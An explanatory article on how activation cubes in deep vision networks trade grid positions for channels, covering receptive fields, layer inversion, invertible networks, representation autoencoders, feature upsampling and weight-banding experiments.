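# Feature visualisation and spatial detail in deep vision networks: how channels and grid positions trade off, and how a layer is reduced to a readable size

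## What a layer of a vision network produces, and how its shape changes with depth

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a prediction, most often a label such as "Labrador retriever", by passing the image through a long series of layers. Each layer takes in a grid of numbers and computes a new one. The first grid is the image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The network's weights determine how each layer computes its grid. They start out random, and engineers adjust them step by step to improve the network's predictions on labelled photographs, typically from ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

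The input and output of such a network are easy to understand because they are pixels and class probabilities, but the layers between are harder to interpret. With depth, the grid gets coarser and the list of numbers at each cell gets longer, up to a thousand or two, which is more than a person can read. Feature visualisation is one of the main tools for understanding what the network has learned. It makes an image, usually by optimisation, that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, presents such images as examples of what a network, or some part of it, responds to.

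### From pixels to an activation cube

A convolution slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across a grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds the products to get one cell of the output. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) gives the example of a 3 × 3 input and a 2 × 2 kernel, which fits in four positions and so produces a 2 × 2 output. Suppose every row of the input is 0, 0, 9 (dark, dark, bright) and both rows of the kernel are −1, 1. Over the two dark columns the sum is 0. Over the dark column and the bright one it is 9 + 9 = 18. The output therefore has 0s in its left column and 18s in its right, marking where the image changes from dark to bright.

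The same four weights apply at every stop, so a shifted edge gives a shifted output. Sharing weights also greatly reduces the number needed. The first layer of ResNet-50, the fifty-layer network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), has 64 kernels of 7 × 7 cells over three colours, or 9,408 weights. It would need about 121 billion if every pair of input and output numbers had its own weight.

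When the input has several numbers per cell, the kernel has a weight for each of them, and it still produces one sum per stop. One kernel thus yields one map, and a layer with 64 kernels yields 64 maps. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture the stack of maps as a cube whose first two axes are places in the image and whose third is the detector. The vocabulary follows from that picture:

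- An *activation* is the number that a unit of the network outputs for a given image, and the *activation cube* holds all activations of one layer for one image, arranged as height × width × channels.
- A *channel* is one detector, run at every place on the grid: one slice through the depth of the cube.
- A *position* is one cell of the height × width grid, and the activations of all channels there form its *activation vector*.
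- A *neuron* is one channel at one position, a single cell of the cube.

The literature uses the word "neuron" loosely. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a single neuron as running on hundreds of overlapping patches per image, which makes it a channel as defined above.

After the sum, most of these networks replace negative results with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), so activations are zero or positive. A border of padding cells around the input prevents a 3 × 3 kernel from shrinking the grid by one cell at each edge. The stride is the number of cells the window moves at each step, and a stride of 2 halves the number of rows and columns. Pooling also slides a window over the grid, but it has no weights. Max pooling keeps the largest number in the window, and average pooling takes the mean. Both treat each channel separately, so the channel count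 stays the same. Global average pooling takes the mean of each channel over the whole grid, which leaves one number per channel. ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling and a final layer that computes scores for the 1,000 classes from the averages.

### How positions and channels trade off

Research in this field often uses two networks, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built GoogLeNet for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). Researchers now usually call it InceptionV1, and its main layers have names such as mixed3a and mixed4d ("inception (3a)" and "inception (4d)" in the original paper). The sizes below come from the architecture tables in the two networks' papers, and the last two columns are calculated from those sizes.

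| Layer | Height × width × channels | Activations per image | Positions : channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 16,725 : 1 |
| ResNet-50, conv2_x | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 12 : 1 |
| ResNet-50, conv3_x | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 1.5 : 1 |
| ResNet-50, conv4_x | 14 × 14 × 1024 | 200,704 | 1 : 5.2 |
| ResNet-50, conv5_x | 7 × 7 × 2048 | 100,352 | 1 : 42 |
| InceptionV1, mixed3a | 28 × 28 × 256 | 200,704 | 3.1 : 1 |
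| InceptionV1, mixed4d | 14 × 14 × 528 | 103,488 | 1 : 2.7 |
| InceptionV1, mixed5b | 7 × 7 × 1024 | 50,176 | 1 : 21 |

From each stage to the next, ResNet-50 halves each side of the grid and doubles the number of channels. This leaves a quarter of the positions with twice as many channels at each, so the total number of values halves. The ratio of positions to channels changes faster, falling by a factor of eight each time. At conv2_x there are 3,136 positions and 256 channels, or about 12 positions per channel. Three stages later there are 49 positions and 2,048 channels, or about 42 channels per position.

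Early in the network, the grid shrinks but the amount of data grows. The conv2_x cube holds more than five times as many numbers as the photograph. Even the final 7 × 7 cube holds two thirds as many as the photograph, so a smaller grid need not mean lost information. Global average pooling then cuts the data severely, from 100,352 numbers to 2,048.

### Why designers double the channels

The factor of two comes from the cost of computing a layer. *cuDNN* (2014), a paper on a software library for such computations, sets out a convolution as seven nested loops. Four of them pick an output cell (which image, which channel, which row, which column), and three add up the products for it, over the input channels and over the rows and columns of the kernel. For one image, then, a 3 × 3 convolution with C channels going in and C coming out, on a grid of H × W positions, has H·W·C outputs, each of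 which takes 9·C multiplications:

cost = 9 · H · W · C²

A 3 × 3 convolution with C input and C output channels on an H × W grid takes 9 · H · W · C² multiplications, so halving H and W while doubling C leaves the cost unchanged. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", which introduced ResNet, doubles the filters when the height and width halve "so as to preserve the time complexity per layer". The 3 × 3 convolutions in ResNet-50 run on 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in the four stages, and each takes about 116 million multiplications.

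Doubling the channels is therefore a compromise between keeping their number constant and quadrupling it. With a constant number, each stage would need a quarter of the computation of the one before. Quadrupling would keep the number of values in the cube constant, but each stage would need four times the computation of the last. Doubling still increases the number of stored weights, because a 3 × 3 convolution with C channels in and out has 9·C² weights whatever the size of its grid. In ResNet-50, that is about 37,000 weights for such a convolution in the first stage and 2.4 million in the last.

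The channel counts in the table for ResNet-50 are four times those its 3 × 3 convolutions use. Each block first reduces the number of channels with a 1 × 1 convolution (a kernel that covers a single position and only mixes channels), runs the 3 × 3 convolution on the reduced channels, and then increases the number again with another 1 × 1 convolution. A single 3 × 3 convolution on all 256 channels of conv2_x would take 1.85 billion multiplications, nearly half of the 3.8 billion the whole network needs.

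Szegedy and colleagues used the same method, designing most of their models to stay within 1.5 billion multiply-adds. In InceptionV1's mixed4d layer, a 1 × 1 convolution cuts the 512 incoming channels to 144 before a 3 × 3 convolution produces 288. This takes about 88 million multiplications, compared with 260 million without the cut. The layer combines these 288 channels with 112, 64 and 64 from three other branches, for a total of 528. When InceptionV1's grid shrinks from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14, the channels increase only from 480 to 512, and the operations per layer fall from 304 million to 73 million instead of staying level. There is a good reason for the convention of doubling the channels when the grid's sides halve, but many working networks depart from it.

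The compute formula explains how much wider a deep layer can be once its grid shrinks. The reason for shrinking the grid has to do with how much of the image each neuron can draw on.

### How much of the image one position covers

A neuron in the first layer depends only on the pixels under its kernel. A neuron in the second depends on several first-layer neurons, each with its own patch of pixels, and so on upwards. The region of the input image that can influence a given neuron is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a recursion for its width that starts at the neuron and works back to the image. Let layer *l* have kernel width *k* and stride *s*, and let *r* be the number of cells, along one side, that feed the chosen neuron. Then

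r(l−1) = s(l) · r(l) + k(l) − s(l), starting from r = 1 at the neuron itself.

The spacing between neighbouring positions, measured in input pixels, is simply the product of all the strides so far.

The opening of ResNet-50 makes a short example: a 7 × 7 convolution with stride 2, a 3 × 3 max pooling with stride 2, and a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 1 (the 1 × 1 convolution in between changes nothing). Going backwards from one neuron after the last of these:

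- through the 3 × 3 convolution: 1 · 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 cells
- through the pooling: 2 · 3 + 3 − 2 = 7 cells
- through the 7 × 7 convolution: 2 · 7 + 7 − 2 = 19 pixels

The neuron depends on a patch of 19 × 19 pixels, and its neighbour's patch starts 2 · 2 · 1 = 4 pixels further on. Another 3 × 3 convolution at this spacing would add 2 · 4 = 8 pixels to the width. In the last stage, where the spacing is 32, each such convolution adds 64 pixels. In ResNet-50, the first two layers account for 11 pixels of the width and the four stages for 24, 64, 192 and 192. The total is 483 pixels, which matches the figure that *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* lists for this network.

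Networks use strides to reach a large receptive field with fewer layers. Reaching 483 pixels with only 3 × 3 convolutions of stride 1, each adding 2 pixels, would take 241 layers. ResNet-50 does it with sixteen 3 × 3 convolutions plus its opening layers. Across a dozen networks, Araujo and colleagues found that classification accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the receptive field, and they conjecture that recognition needs a large one. The networks also differ in depth, width and much else, as they point out, so the correlation alone can't confirm the conjecture.

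A receptive field of 483 pixels is more than twice as wide as the 224-pixel image, and the part beyond the image covers padding. In principle, any of the 49 positions in the last grid can depend on any pixel. The receptive fields of adjacent positions are centred 32 pixels apart, so two side-by-side neighbours share 451 of their 483 columns. If a 7 × 7 grid is drawn over the photograph, the architecture does not guarantee that each position represents the 32-pixel tile beneath it.

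The assumption is less bad than those numbers suggest, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the neuron more than pixels near its edges. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the neuron's output with respect to that pixel. In a stack of four one-dimensional layers with kernels two cells wide, all weights equal to 1 and no ReLU, the receptive field is five pixels wide, and each pixel's derivative is the number of paths from it to the neuron, which gives 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. With twenty layers, the middle pixel has 184,756 paths and the pixels at the edges have one each. These are binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as layers are added. The width of the bell grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive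 field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the region that matters, called the effective receptive field, takes up a shrinking share of the whole.

The proof covers idealised networks, but measurements on untrained networks with random weights came close to its prediction. Effective size grew as depth to the power 0.56, compared with 0.5 in the theory. Two trained networks also had effective fields smaller than their theoretical ones. In a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after, or around 30% of the theoretical width. In a small classifier for 32 × 32 images, the effective field also grew during training but still did not fill the image, although the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide.

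The 30% figure comes from only two networks, so we shouldn't assume it holds for ResNet-50. The exact size also depends on the cutoff, which Luo and colleagues set at about 5% of the central pixel's influence. Their measure is a derivative, which captures the effect of small changes and may understate the effect of a whole object near the edge of the field. Still, the general shape is hard to avoid because it follows from counting paths. Luo and colleagues infer that much local information survives many layers of convolution and that deep layers may retain information about position.

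### Two senses in which the grid stays fixed

Most layers keep the grid the same size. In ResNet-50, all eighteen convolutions in the conv4_x stage (six blocks of three) produce a 14 × 14 grid. In InceptionV1, the five main layers from mixed4a to mixed4e all have a 14 × 14 grid, while the number of channels rises from 512 to 832. Within such a run, the network computes new channels at the same grid positions, so a researcher can follow one position from layer to layer without a change of scale, although its receptive field keeps growing.

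A vision transformer keeps the same grid size in every layer. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector with one learned linear map, and passes the vectors through a stack of identically structured layers that preserve their number and length. The base model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 patches, so the cube is 14 × 14 × 768 from the first layer to the last, plus one extra vector used for classification. Without that vector, the cube has 150,528 numbers, as many as the input image, because a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours also has 768 values. The large model has vectors of 1,024 numbers, so with the same patch size its cube is a third larger than the image.

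The amount of computation also limits how fine this grid can be. In a transformer, every position exchanges information with every other through self-attention, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of positions. The image's 196 patches form about 38,000 pairs, while its 50,176 pixels would form 2.5 billion. Self-attention also spans the whole image from the first layer on, so the receptive-field recursion adds no information here. Each position begins as a particular patch, but we can only learn by measuring how closely its vector still relates to that patch ten layers later.

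Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids that feed a ResNet's activation cube into a transformer, with one activation vector in place of each patch. The terms "position" and "channel" still apply.

### How much there is to read

InceptionV1 has nine main layers, from mixed3a to mixed5b, with 5,488 channels in total. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* calculates that a full catalogue of these channels would need more than 50,000 images. Each channel would have two optimised images, one for positive activations and one for negative, plus the four photographs that excite it most and the four that excite it least. ResNet-50 would need more images, since its sixteen blocks output 15,104 channels in total.

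The catalogue is the same for every photograph, so a team could compile it once, but activations change with every input. For a single photograph, the mixed4d layer produces 103,488 activations, one per neuron, and the nine layers together produce about 1.24 million. Reading mixed4d's activations at one per second would take about 29 hours. A reader can skip the many that are zero or close to it, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats even the hundreds of channels in one layer, before they are split by position, as potentially overwhelming. Cutting the cube along one axis, by position or by channel, shortens the list but hides information that the other cut would show.

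## Rebuilding the image from a deep layer: how much detail survives

Inversion tests what a layer encodes by trying to rebuild the image from that layer's activations. This is more direct than counting the activations, which doesn't show what they encode. If detail reappears correctly, either the activations contained it or the reconstruction method supplied it. Missing detail may be gone from the activations, or the method may have been too weak to extract it.

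The early studies inverted AlexNet, which Krizhevsky and colleagues published in 2012. It has five convolutional layers, CONV1 to CONV5, followed by three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8, in which every output depends on every input. The input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers. After pooling, CONV5 is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 channels, or 9,216 numbers. FC6 and FC7 have 4,096 channels each and no grid, and FC8 has one score for each of the 1,000 classes.

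### Two ways to invert a layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treat inversion as a search. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the image produces nearly the same activations as the original. Let x be the image under construction, Φ(x) its activations at the chosen layer, and Φ₀ the activations of the original photograph. Apart from a scale factor, they minimise

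‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + a · Σ (pixel value)⁶ + b · Σ (difference between neighbouring pixels)²

The first term is the distance between the two sets of activations. The other two form an image prior, which steers the search towards images that look like photographs: one penalises extreme pixel values, and the other penalises abrupt changes between neighbours. The search needs a prior because many noise-like patterns produce almost the same activations as a photograph. (If the first term rewards a high activation of one unit instead, the same procedure makes the optimised images of single units used in feature visualisation.)

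Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations into pixels. For the fully connected layers, the decoder first arranges its numbers into a 4 × 4 grid with 256 channels. It then alternates upsampling and convolution until it reaches a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels. They trained a separate decoder for each AlexNet layer on ImageNet photographs and kept AlexNet's own weights fixed. The training loss is the squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. The ideal output under that loss is the average of all natural images that could have produced the activations, weighted by how common each one is:

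E[x | Φ(x) = Φ₀]

A decoder takes a long time to train but then needs about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for the search.

A toy layer shows how the two answers differ. Its only activation is the absolute difference between two pixels, so an original pair of (0, 10) gives an activation of 10. The search may end at (0, 10), (10, 0) or (3, 13), depending on the starting noise, so repeating it reveals different images that give the same activation. If the training photographs contain only (0, 10) and (10, 0), equally often, the decoder returns their average, (5, 5), a flat grey pair with an activation of 0. This pair could not have been the original, but it is closer to (0, 10) than (10, 0) is, at a distance of 7.1 instead of 14.1. In a real reconstruction, such averages appear as blur wherever the activations don't determine the pixels.

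### How the error changes with depth

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 validation photographs from each of twenty successive processing steps of AlexNet. They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the original's, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. The error was 10.0% after the first convolution, 14.4% after the third, 25.7% after the fifth, 18.6% at FC6 and 8.5% at FC8. The peak at the fifth convolution comes largely from a stronger smoothing prior, which they chose for the deeper layers because it gave more readable images. With their weakest prior, the error there was 12.6%.

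A search has only 1,000 numbers to match at FC8, and a great many images match them, so the low figure there doesn't mean that FC8 contains more of the picture than the first layer. The reconstructions get steadily worse with depth. Those from the convolutional layers look like increasingly fuzzy photographs, while those from the fully connected layers are compositions of parts similar to those in the original. Reconstructions of a flamingo from FC7 and FC8 show several copies of the bird or its parts in different places and at different sizes. With a much weaker prior, the activations still matched closely, but the images barely resembled photographs.

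The later paper *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) compares both methods by their error in pixels and their error in activations. In each pair of numbers, the pixel error comes first. On both scales, 100% is the average distance between two different test images.

| Method | CONV5, pooled | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
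| Search, Mahendran and Vedaldi | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Decoder, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| Decoder with added losses, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

A decoder that ignored the activations and always returned the average photograph would have a pixel error of about 1/√2, or 71%, because the expected squared distance between two random images is twice that between one image and the average. The search does no better than this baseline at any of the four layers, because it returns an arbitrary image from a large set, but the 2015 decoder does better at all four. Comparing its squared errors with the baseline's suggests that it recovers roughly three quarters of the variation in pixel values from CONV5, half from FC6 and a third from FC8. These shares are minimums, since a better decoder might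 recover more.

The 2016 paper also confirms, in a real network, the odd result seen with the grey pair. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder for FC6 on pixel error alone. Its images were blurry and had a pixel error of 46%, but their activations differed from those of the originals by 79%.

### What AlexNet's last layers retain

Even at FC8, the reconstructions in the 2015 study have the right colours and large objects in roughly the right places. FC8 has no grid, so its channels must encode position. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested colour more closely by changing the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. The reconstructions from FC8 reproduced each colour precisely. They also found that the five largest of the 1,000 class scores contributed little to the reconstruction, which depended mainly on the other 995, so a network's top predictions are a poor summary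 of what its last layer encodes about an image.

They also tested how much the exact size of an activation matters. For each layer, they replaced all non-zero activations with a single positive value and passed the result through the same decoder. The reconstruction hardly changed at FC6, and to a lesser degree at FC7, so nearly all the information that the decoder used lay in which channels were active. Setting a random half of the activations to zero degraded the reconstruction much more. Removing the weakest half of the active channels had little effect, which suggests that an activation's size is related to its importance even where its exact value makes little difference to the reconstruction. This result may not carry over to other networks. When they trained AlexNet and the decoder together to reproduce images (an autoencoder), the reconstructions became very sensitive to the same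 changes. They attribute the on–off code to training for classification with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

The autoencoder has the same layer sizes as the fixed network, so comparing the two also separates the effect of a layer's shape from the effect of its training. The autoencoder reconstructed images almost perfectly from CONV5's 6 × 6 grid, and its reconstructions from the fully connected layers were far better than the fixed network's. A 6 × 6 × 256 cube can therefore hold much more detail than AlexNet stores in it. Part of the loss comes from training the network to classify, which doesn't require it to preserve the remaining detail.

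### Detail that comes from the decoder

A decoder trained on a million photographs learns what photographs usually look like, and can use this to fill in what the activations leave out. The clearest example in the 2015 study comes from decoders that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained on older hand-designed image descriptors rather than network activations. One such descriptor, HOG, records the directions of edges in small cells. They computed the descriptors from greyscale images, so these contained no colour, but trained the decoders to produce colour images. Sky, sea, grass and trees often came out in the right colours, though people were sometimes grey and some objects were the wrong colour. Decoders for AlexNet's fully connected layers also produced somewhat realistic pictures from random activations that belonged to no photograph.

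A correct colour in one reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the layer encodes colour. The blue apple is better evidence, because a decoder couldn't infer its colour from typical apples. More generally, if changing a property in the photograph changes it correctly in the reconstruction, the activations must encode that property.

The problem grows as reconstructions get sharper. Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 paper added an adversarial loss, in which another network learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs and the decoder learns to produce images that this network classifies as real. A further loss compares the activations that the reconstruction and the original produce in a comparison network. The results look far more like photographs, but the table shows higher pixel errors than for the blurry decoder at every layer. With only the pixel and adversarial losses,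 the images were sharp but showed objects that were not in the originals, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry version satisfies those two losses. An adversarial decoder adds plausible texture where the activations leave detail undetermined, so the reader loses the blur that would have shown where detail was missing.

### Moving positions into channels without losing anything

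AlexNet loses detail, but that doesn't show whether a network must lose detail to classify well. One way to find out is to build a network that loses none. Such a network first needs a way to shrink the grid without discarding values. For example, a 2 × 2 block of positions in one channel, with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be stored as four channels at a single position. Each side of the grid halves, the number of channels quadruples, and every value is kept. Five such steps turn a 224 × 224 × 3 image into a cube of 7 × 7 × 3,072, which has the same 150,528 numbers in a different arrangement. ResNet-50 only doubles its channels when it halves each side of the grid from one stage to the next, so the number of values halves each time.

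Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, combined this rearrangement with layers that have an exact inverse. Each block splits the channels into two halves, *u* and *v*, and computes

new *u* = *v*, new *v* = *u* + F(*v*)

where F is a small stack of convolutions and ReLUs. If *u* = 3, *v* = 5 and F(5) = 4, the output is (5, 7). To go back, read *v* = 5 from the first half, compute F(5) = 4 again and subtract it from 7 to get *u* = 3. F itself doesn't need an inverse, so it can discard as much as it likes.

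They trained two versions on ImageNet. In the table, top-1 error is the share of validation images whose highest-scoring class is wrong. RevNet is an earlier network with similar blocks that still uses strides and max pooling.

| Network | Top-1 error | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wider, with zeros added as extra channels | 24.7% | 181 million |
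| i-RevNet, 150,528 numbers at every layer | 26.7% | 29 million |

The second i-RevNet rebuilt validation images from its last convolutional layer with a relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the computer's rounding error. The network loses information only after that layer, when it averages over all positions and computes the class scores. A network can therefore classify ImageNet images accurately without discarding detail in its convolutional layers, although the invertible network was 1.5 to 2 percentage points less accurate than a non-invertible one with the same number of weights. A 7 × 7 grid can also preserve every pixel of the image if it has enough channels.

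None of this shows that ordinary networks retain everything. ResNet-50 has fewer numbers in its last cube than in its input, and its max pooling and ReLUs can map different inputs to the same output. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) builds another kind of invertible network and compares it with an ordinary ResNet. It concludes that invertibility without special constraints is "unlikely, but possible", and hard to predict for a given network.

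Even in i-RevNet, the last layer responds only weakly to much of the detail in an image. Jacobsen and colleagues measured its response to small changes of a photograph in different directions. The 10,000 strongest of about 150,000 directions accounted for 97% of the total response (measured as the sum of squares), so most small changes to the pixels barely alter the activations. The exact formula can recover them, but a decoder that has to learn the inverse from examples would probably miss many. The classifier also seems to need very little of this detail. On a 100-class task, the accuracy of simple classifiers on the averaged final channels fell noticeably only when the researchers kept about 200 principal components (the directions of greatest variation) or fewer. A layer can therefore contain detail that plays no part in the prediction, and successfully rebuilding the image does not show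 which detail the prediction uses.

### Decoders on frozen encoders

Inversion has recently become a practical tool for generating images. A generator can produce a vision network's activations, which a decoder then turns into pixels. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for three vision transformers, leaving the transformers' weights unchanged. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, SigLIP2 learned from images with text, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. For a 256 × 256 image, the base-size encoders give a 16 × 16 grid with 768 channels. As with ViT-B/16, the cube has as many numbers as the image, 196,608. SD-VAE, an autoencoder widely used for image generation, compresses the same image to 32 × 32 × 4, or 4,096 numbers.

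They measure reconstruction FID (rFID), which compares the statistics of a whole set of reconstructions with those of the original photographs (lower is better). MAE scored 0.16, DINOv2 0.49 and SigLIP2 0.53, all better than SD-VAE's 0.62. Zheng and colleagues take these scores as evidence against the common belief that encoders trained for meaning lose low-level detail, but rFID is too lenient to support that conclusion by itself. It does not compare each reconstruction with its own original, and the training includes an adversarial loss, so plausible invented texture can score well. The score also depends on the size of the decoder. With DINOv2's activations fixed, a larger decoder improved it from 0.58 to 0.49.

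The last layer does less well when its reconstructions are compared with the originals pixel by pixel. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error in decibels, where higher is better. Its baseline, which decodes only the encoder's last layer, reached an rFID of 0.60 and a PSNR of 18.93. The rFID is on a par with SD-VAE's, which indicates that the reconstructions have realistic statistics. But they get many details wrong, since a PSNR of 18.93 corresponds to a typical error of 11% of the brightness range, or about 29 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

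Singh and colleagues then summed the activations of the last 23 of the 24 layers in DINOv3-L, a newer and larger relative of DINOv2. The sum is no larger than the activations of one layer. The PSNR rose to 27.03, a typical error of about 11 steps, and the rFID fell to 0.18. A linear classifier was almost as accurate on the sum (85.24%) as on the last layer (85.39%). A vision transformer never shrinks its grid, yet much of the fine detail is easier to recover from its earlier layers than from its last. Shrinking grids therefore can't be the only reason detail becomes harder to recover with depth.

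In *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured each layer's contribution by averaging its effect on PSNR over many combinations of layers. The five shallowest layers contributed most. With a standard decoder, leaving one shallow layer out of the average of all 23 lowered PSNR by up to 3 decibels, which means twice the squared error. With a decoder trained on random subsets of layers, the loss was less than 0.5 decibels. Both decoders used the same encoder, so most of the 3-decibel loss came from the standard decoder's sensitivity to a missing layer and not from missing information. With all 23 layers present, the new decoder raised PSNR from 27.04 to 27.52 but worsened rFID from 0.18 to 0.42, so how well a layer appears to preserve detail can also depend on the measure.

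### Finer feature grids

Other researchers try to recover a finer grid of activation vectors instead of the image. A vision transformer with 14-pixel patches turns a 224 × 224 image into 16 × 16 positions. The simplest way to enlarge that grid is bilinear interpolation, which *AnyUp* (2025) describes as the standard choice in many applications. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring activation vectors according to distance alone, so the boundary between a dog and the grass behind it blurs.

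*Upsample Anything* (2025) summarises two variants of FeatUp, an early learned method. One uses the photograph as a guide. For a pixel halfway between a position on the dog and a position on the grass, bilinear interpolation gives each position's activation vector a weight of one half. FeatUp's guided filter also compares colours, so if the pixel is green, most of the weight goes to the grass vector. The boundary in the new grid then falls where the colour changes in the photograph, while the content of the vectors still comes from the encoder.

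Later methods replace the filter with attention, which computes separate weights over the coarse positions for each fine position. According to *RaysUp* (2026), LoftUp represents the fine positions by image pixels and coordinates, and the coarse positions by the encoder's activations. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and Serrano, 2025) also uses the input image as a high-resolution guide. *AnyUp* is intended as a single upsampler for any encoder, although *UPLiFT* (2026) points out that AnyUp's initial training still uses the activations of a particular one.

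According to *UPLiFT*, the guided version of FeatUp enlarges each side of the grid by a factor of 16, and LoftUp and JAFAR enlarge it by a factor of 14. For DINOv2's small model, which has 384 channels, a factor of 14 turns 98,304 activations into about 19.3 million. The upsampler computes all of them from the original activations, the photograph's 150,528 pixel values, and its own weights, which hold general knowledge about images but no further information about this photograph.

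FeatUp's other variant comes closer to recovering detail from the encoder. It fits a small network to each image so that the fine grid, once reduced, matches the encoder's coarse activations for several transformed views of the image. Shifting a view by a few pixels, for instance, makes the patches fall in different places, so the encoder produces new measurements. But these come from extra runs of the encoder and were not in the original cube. The small network also receives each pixel's colour, so the photograph can still contribute edges directly. One could separate the two sources by keeping the activations fixed and swapping in a guide image whose edges lie elsewhere, because boundaries that move with the guide do not come from the activations.

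The encoder never produces a fine grid, so there is also no true one to check the result against. Couairon and colleagues train their upsampler without high-resolution targets and at small enlargement factors. They report that it works at much larger factors and beats earlier upsamplers on several practical tasks. A correct boundary is useful for a task such as labelling every pixel, even if it comes from the photograph. But because a sharp outline in a guided map may come only from the photograph, it may not show what the layer encodes.

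## Training experiments: where position is stored when the grid shrinks

Inversion and upsampling are used to study a network that is already trained. Researchers can also change a network's architecture or training images, retrain it and see where the spatial information goes. These experiments can identify causes because the researchers choose what differs between two runs. The results also affect how to read a heat map of a deep layer, which colours each position by, for example, the activation of one channel or the evidence for one class. Several experiments revealed further reasons why a bright cell need not reflect the patch of the photograph beneath it.

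### Stripes in the last layer's weights

Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, examined the kernels in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19, another ImageNet classifier. Each cell of a kernel has one weight for each channel of the previous layer. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to compress these weights to three numbers per cell, which they displayed as red, green and blue. Nearly all the kernels showed horizontal stripes. No other part of the networks looked so uniform, and at first the researchers thought the stripes were a bug.

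A striped kernel treats left and right alike but distinguishes up from down, which could be useful before global average pooling. For example, a toy grid might have one column of three positions, with sky at the top, nothing in the middle and grass at the bottom. The sky and grass channels each average 1/3, and turning the picture upside down changes neither average. A third channel could add the sky activation from the cell above to the grass activation from the cell below, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. This gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, so the channel's average is 1/3. For the upside-down picture its average is 0, so the two pictures can still be distinguished after pooling.

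To find out what causes the stripes, Petrov and colleagues built a simpler network that reliably had them. It has six groups of convolutions with pooling between them, then global average pooling down to 512 numbers, and a fully connected layer with 1,001 outputs. They then changed one thing at a time:

- Rotating all the images by 90° turned the stripes vertical. Their direction therefore comes from the photographs, where up and down differ more consistently than left and right.
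- Removing global average pooling abolished the stripes. The fully connected layer then received all 7 × 7 positions separately, so it needed 49 times as many weights (about 25 million instead of 0.5 million), and the network overfitted its training images.
- Averaging along each row only, which keeps the seven rows separate, removed the stripes from the last layer, 5b. But clear stripes were visible in the layer before it, 5a, which they found surprising.

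They repeated the first two changes in InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG19, training each from scratch. Rotation turned the stripes in all three networks. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 but not in VGG19. VGG19's standard design partly explains this exception, because it has only a small max pooling at that point and still passes a 7 × 7 grid to its first fully connected layer. The exception still shows that stripes can form without global averaging. AlexNet also passes a grid to its fully connected layers, but it has no stripes.

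The experiments therefore show that, in the networks that average over the whole grid, the averaging causes the stripes, because they disappear without it. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the networks learn stripes to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy. This is plausible, and it fits their observation that the weights in AlexNet's first fully connected layer vary strongly with vertical position. But they don't report how much positional information the averaged channels contain with and without stripes. The row-only averaging result is also hard to explain with this hypothesis, because the final layer could read vertical position directly from the rows, yet stripes still appeared one layer earlier.

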